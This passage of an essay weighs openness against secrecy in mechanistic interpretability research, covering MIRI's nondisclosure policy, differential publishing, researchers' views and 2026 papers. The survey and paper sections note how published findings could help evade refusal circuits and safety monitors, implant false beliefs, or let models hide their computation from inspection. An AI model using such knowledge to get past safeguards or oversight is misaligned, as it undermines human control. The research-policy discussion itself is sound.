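The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than either company. In November 2018, its *2018 Update* (2018) announced new research directions and explained why MIRI would share less of its work by default. Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, whereas most academics publish by default. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy applied to its research overall.

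MIRI's new work aimed at what the institute called deconfusion, which means turning muddled questions about AI into ones people can reason about clearly. This was not interpretability in the sense used here, but it raised a similar worry that people who understand intelligence better might build it sooner. Soares wrote the announcement and later wrote about closing interpretability research.

Secrecy did not immediately stop MIRI from recruiting. In the 2019 review, it reported three more research staff than at its late 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, and it expected to hire several others that year. This is only weak evidence that closed research can attract people, because MIRI already had a reputation and a public body of work, which a new group would lack.

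According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI concentrated on this engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, then spent several years considering other options before making policy and communications its priority. A member of its communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, though much less than before. If the nondisclosure policy is still in force, it now applies to much less research.

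MIRI's secrecy shows how hard it is to judge later whether withholding research was the right decision. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI kept back anything that would have sped up AI, and they can't learn from the approaches that didn't work. It would be wrong to blame the secrecy for MIRI's turn to policy, because research programmes that publish openly also fail and MIRI had other reasons for the change.

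### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan wanted researchers to have more options than silence and full publicity. In their 2023 post, they arranged the usual channels by how much effort they take and how many people they reach:

| Channel | Who reads the work |
|---|---|
| Private document or draft | A small circle that the researchers trust to keep it confidential, usually without newcomers |
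| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Anyone, but a high share of the readers care about alignment |
| Preprint server | Academics, who seldom count blog posts as research |
| Leading conference | A large and mixed audience, most of which does not work on safety |

Under their proposal, basic insights into networks would start at the top of the table because they could change how engineers design or train models. Probes could go lower, and a paper that finds another circuit could go anywhere in the table.

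Researchers may need to share results on the same topic through different channels. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a way of splitting activations into sparse features would be a less risky solution to superposition than a fundamental insight that revealed the features everywhere in a transformer. They also advised researchers to be cautious by default and to ask a more experienced colleague when in doubt.

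They believed that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small number of researchers who work on similar problems. If so, a forum post can sometimes be better than either a conference paper or no publication at all. Suppose a conference paper would bring *s* months of safety progress and *c* months of capability progress, while a forum post would bring 90 per cent of the safety progress but only half of the capability progress. Submitting the paper as well would then add 0.1*s* months of safety progress and 0.5*c* months of capability progress. If a month of each counts equally, submitting it is worthwhile only if *s* is more than five times *c*.

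This calculation assumes that authors can control how far their work spreads, but Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that authors often can't. Neel Nanda's work on the network that adds numbers using trigonometry spread widely among academics after he described it in a series of tweets. Three of the four channels are open to anyone with an internet connection. They differ mostly in how many people notice the work, and AI agents that search the literature could make this difference smaller, because an agent looking for ways to improve attention mechanisms can read an obscure forum post as easily as a famous paper. The important boundary may therefore be between a private draft and anything public.

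That boundary is hard on people without connections. One commenter, who had nearly finished an interpretability paper and thought it might be sensitive, offered to send it to the trusted circle first if Hobbhahn and Chan would provide a link. When asked how sharing could work beyond a single research group, James Payor, who favoured more secrecy, had no better answer, especially for independent researchers and small organisations. He wondered about a version of LessWrong on which authors choose their readers, perhaps with legal promises not to use the work for capabilities, but he couldn't picture it working.

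### What individual researchers would do

Nanda thought that what researchers study matters more than whether they publish it. He wanted the field to admire rigorous understanding of models, and said he would be sad if people gained status in it by making models better. He thought research that would do direct harm if published was mostly not worth doing. He was firmly against secrecy in general because interpretability is a hard problem and he wanted a large field to work on it, including academics who are excited about capabilities. He thought "do no harm" would be an unrealistic standard for a field that included them.

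Nanda worried about direct effects on capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example. He thought indirect effects, such as an insight that somebody else builds on years later, were too hard to predict, and that trying to predict them would paralyse people. The H3 architecture shows that the distinction is not always clear. Nanda counted the work on induction heads as a direct effect, but other people built on it to design H3, which fits his description of an indirect effect.

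Nanda thought newcomers worried far too much about advancing capabilities by accident, because a first project without a mentor will probably not produce good research at all. Hobbhahn and Chan also advised newcomers to worry less, and a junior researcher thanked them for it. The advice is sound for most beginners. If one does find something important, asking an experienced researcher before posting it takes little effort.

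Stephen Casper agreed that it is often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish, because even unpublished work carries risks from misuse and imitation. He saw some value in helping cautious developers stay competitive, so he did not rule out risky projects, but he thought the people who do them should have no financial stake in the results. This condition would be hard for AI companies to meet, because many of their researchers own shares.

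Casper gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of other work that deserved the same scrutiny. It was changing the world in 2023, and people were only then asking whether developing it had been a good idea. He thought much mechanistic interpretability might not matter greatly to engineers, for either safety or capabilities. In his view, methods that make networks easier to read but worse at their tasks are especially worth publishing, since capability researchers have little use for them.

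A contributor who gave only his first name, Richard, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He suspected that the objections came mostly from a moral rule against contributing to harm, and less from an estimate of the effects. He was sceptical of applying new rules of this kind to such complicated decisions. He argued that even someone who cared about moral rules should first worry about other things, such as the relationship between the effective altruism movement and AI companies.

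Richard may be right about some people's motives, but the argument for withholding does not depend on a moral rule. Soares, for example, preferred a closed network because of the consequences he expected from openness. A reply to him also has to estimate those consequences, which Richard did not do.

The contributors differ most clearly on superposition. Hobbhahn and Chan would show a fundamental insight about it to trusted readers first. Nanda called superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thought understanding it better was well worth the effect on capabilities. He was also interested in using interpretability to train models, as Goodfire now does. He expected this to help both capabilities and alignment, and wanted people to find out whether it worked or merely made failures harder to see.

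Nanda and Casper recommend avoiding dangerous projects, which requires researchers to recognise the danger before they start. Anthropic's review comes at the end, when people know what they have found. By then the result may be hard to keep quiet, because colleagues have heard about it and the researchers want credit for their work. Conjecture tried to solve this by making projects secret at the start and deciding about release later, which meant hiding many harmless results for a while.

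### A survey that defends openness

In discussing openness in their November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues accept that interpretability is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. A published account of the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests could help an attacker write requests that do not activate it. People who know which features a monitor checks can look for inputs that avoid activating them. Methods for correcting a false belief in a model can also implant one.

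They nevertheless reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research. They think advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets other people check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They want developers to deal with the danger by using several different safeguards and testing them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

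Barez and colleagues do make exceptions. They say researchers should weigh the harm that a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour could do, and withhold it when the harm is too great. If an analysis concerns a flaw in a model already in use, researchers should help the developer fix it before publishing, much as security researchers do with software bugs. This works best for flaws that someone can repair, because publication does much less damage after the repair.

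This advice barely addresses the argument for withholding. The survey sorts the risks of mechanistic interpretability into four groups: false confidence, failures in use, exploitation by attackers and diverting resources from other research. It does not include faster progress in capabilities, although the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* did. A developer can fix a flawed safeguard before publication, but has no comparable fix when a paper might help someone design a better model. The survey's case for independent scrutiny still applies, because secrecy would hide mistakes whatever the reason for it.

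Barez and colleagues also warn that if researchers publish their methods, sufficiently capable models might learn to arrange their computation so that researchers cannot read it with those methods. They fear an arms race with no clear end, in which better methods lead models to become harder to inspect. This risk could justify keeping a few tests private, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggested, even if researchers publish everything else.

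### What people released in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at competing companies published joint work in these years, such as Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems, which appeared in a journal in September 2025. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks with their survey that let readers reproduce key findings. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and Goodfire's hallucination experiment also became public.

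Academic authors often have to answer questions about risk when they submit a paper. One widely used conference checklist includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) answers that the question does not apply because its model is not high-risk. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives the same answer on the grounds that it releases only research code.

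Both answers are reasonable, but the question is about data and models such as image generators. An author who had discovered something like induction heads could honestly answer that it did not apply, because the hazard would be the idea itself, and the paper might not release a model. The checklist therefore does little to identify the results that worried Hobbhahn and Chan.

Some papers discuss risk at greater length. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for tracing the circuit a model uses on a single prompt. The paper considers whether people could use such findings to disable the safety circuits of an openly available model, but notes that attackers already have simpler ways to do this. It also states that the method does not improve a model's ability to generate text. This is surely true of the method itself, but the statement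 does not address what a designer could learn from the circuits it finds, which could still be useful.

*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) studies how a language model recognises security flaws in code. Its authors found a mechanism that responds to signs of safe programming and acknowledged that an attacker could write flawed code that gets past it. They published because they judged the benefits of transparency to outweigh this risk. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that interpretations can be fragile when they rely on a simpler network in place of the original. An attacker could exploit this to make an interpretation misleading. Its authors considered disclosure clearly beneficial because the same insight lets people certify when an interpretation deserves trust.

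The most cautious release in this group was *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a tool that uses sparse autoencoders to examine how a model refuses dangerous requests about biology. An attacker could use its scores to improve the wording of such requests. Users must therefore accept a licence that forbids harmful use, and sign a statement before they can see the most sensitive material. The paper openly reports weaknesses in refusals because anyone could observe them by ordinary testing. It recommends that later users who discover a new way to switch refusals off tell the model's developer before publishing it.

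This is differential publishing in practice. The paper's case for openness is in effect that *q* is high, since others could easily make the same findings and withholding them would have achieved little. But its precautions were against misuse. A licence can forbid someone to make a weapon, and a court might enforce it, whereas it would be much harder to forbid an engineer to think of a better architecture after reading a paper.

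These six papers are not a representative sample of the field, but their authors mostly explain why the work will not help attackers. Only the statement in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* mentions capabilities, in half a sentence. Nobody has to estimate how many months sooner the next generation of models might arrive because of a paper.

None of these releases involved a method that its developers had first withheld for fear of speeding up capabilities. That is weak evidence about how often laboratories withhold methods, because a laboratory that does so has little reason to announce it. A delay counts as withholding for safety only if safety is the reason for it and it lasts longer than testing and writing require. Anthropic's private use of natural language autoencoders before their release does not count, since most research groups use a method before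 they publish it.

Outsiders will seldom know why a laboratory delays or withholds a result. Goodfire, for example, published Cammarata's essay on readable neurons before the essay's technical companion paper. The simplest explanation is that the paper was not finished, but caution or commercial interest could also explain the gap. Conjecture limited its policy on withholding information to information that could advance AGI, and explicitly excluded anything that would merely embarrass the company. A laboratory that separated its reasons in this way and recorded them could later show an auditor which results it had withheld for safety and which for profit.
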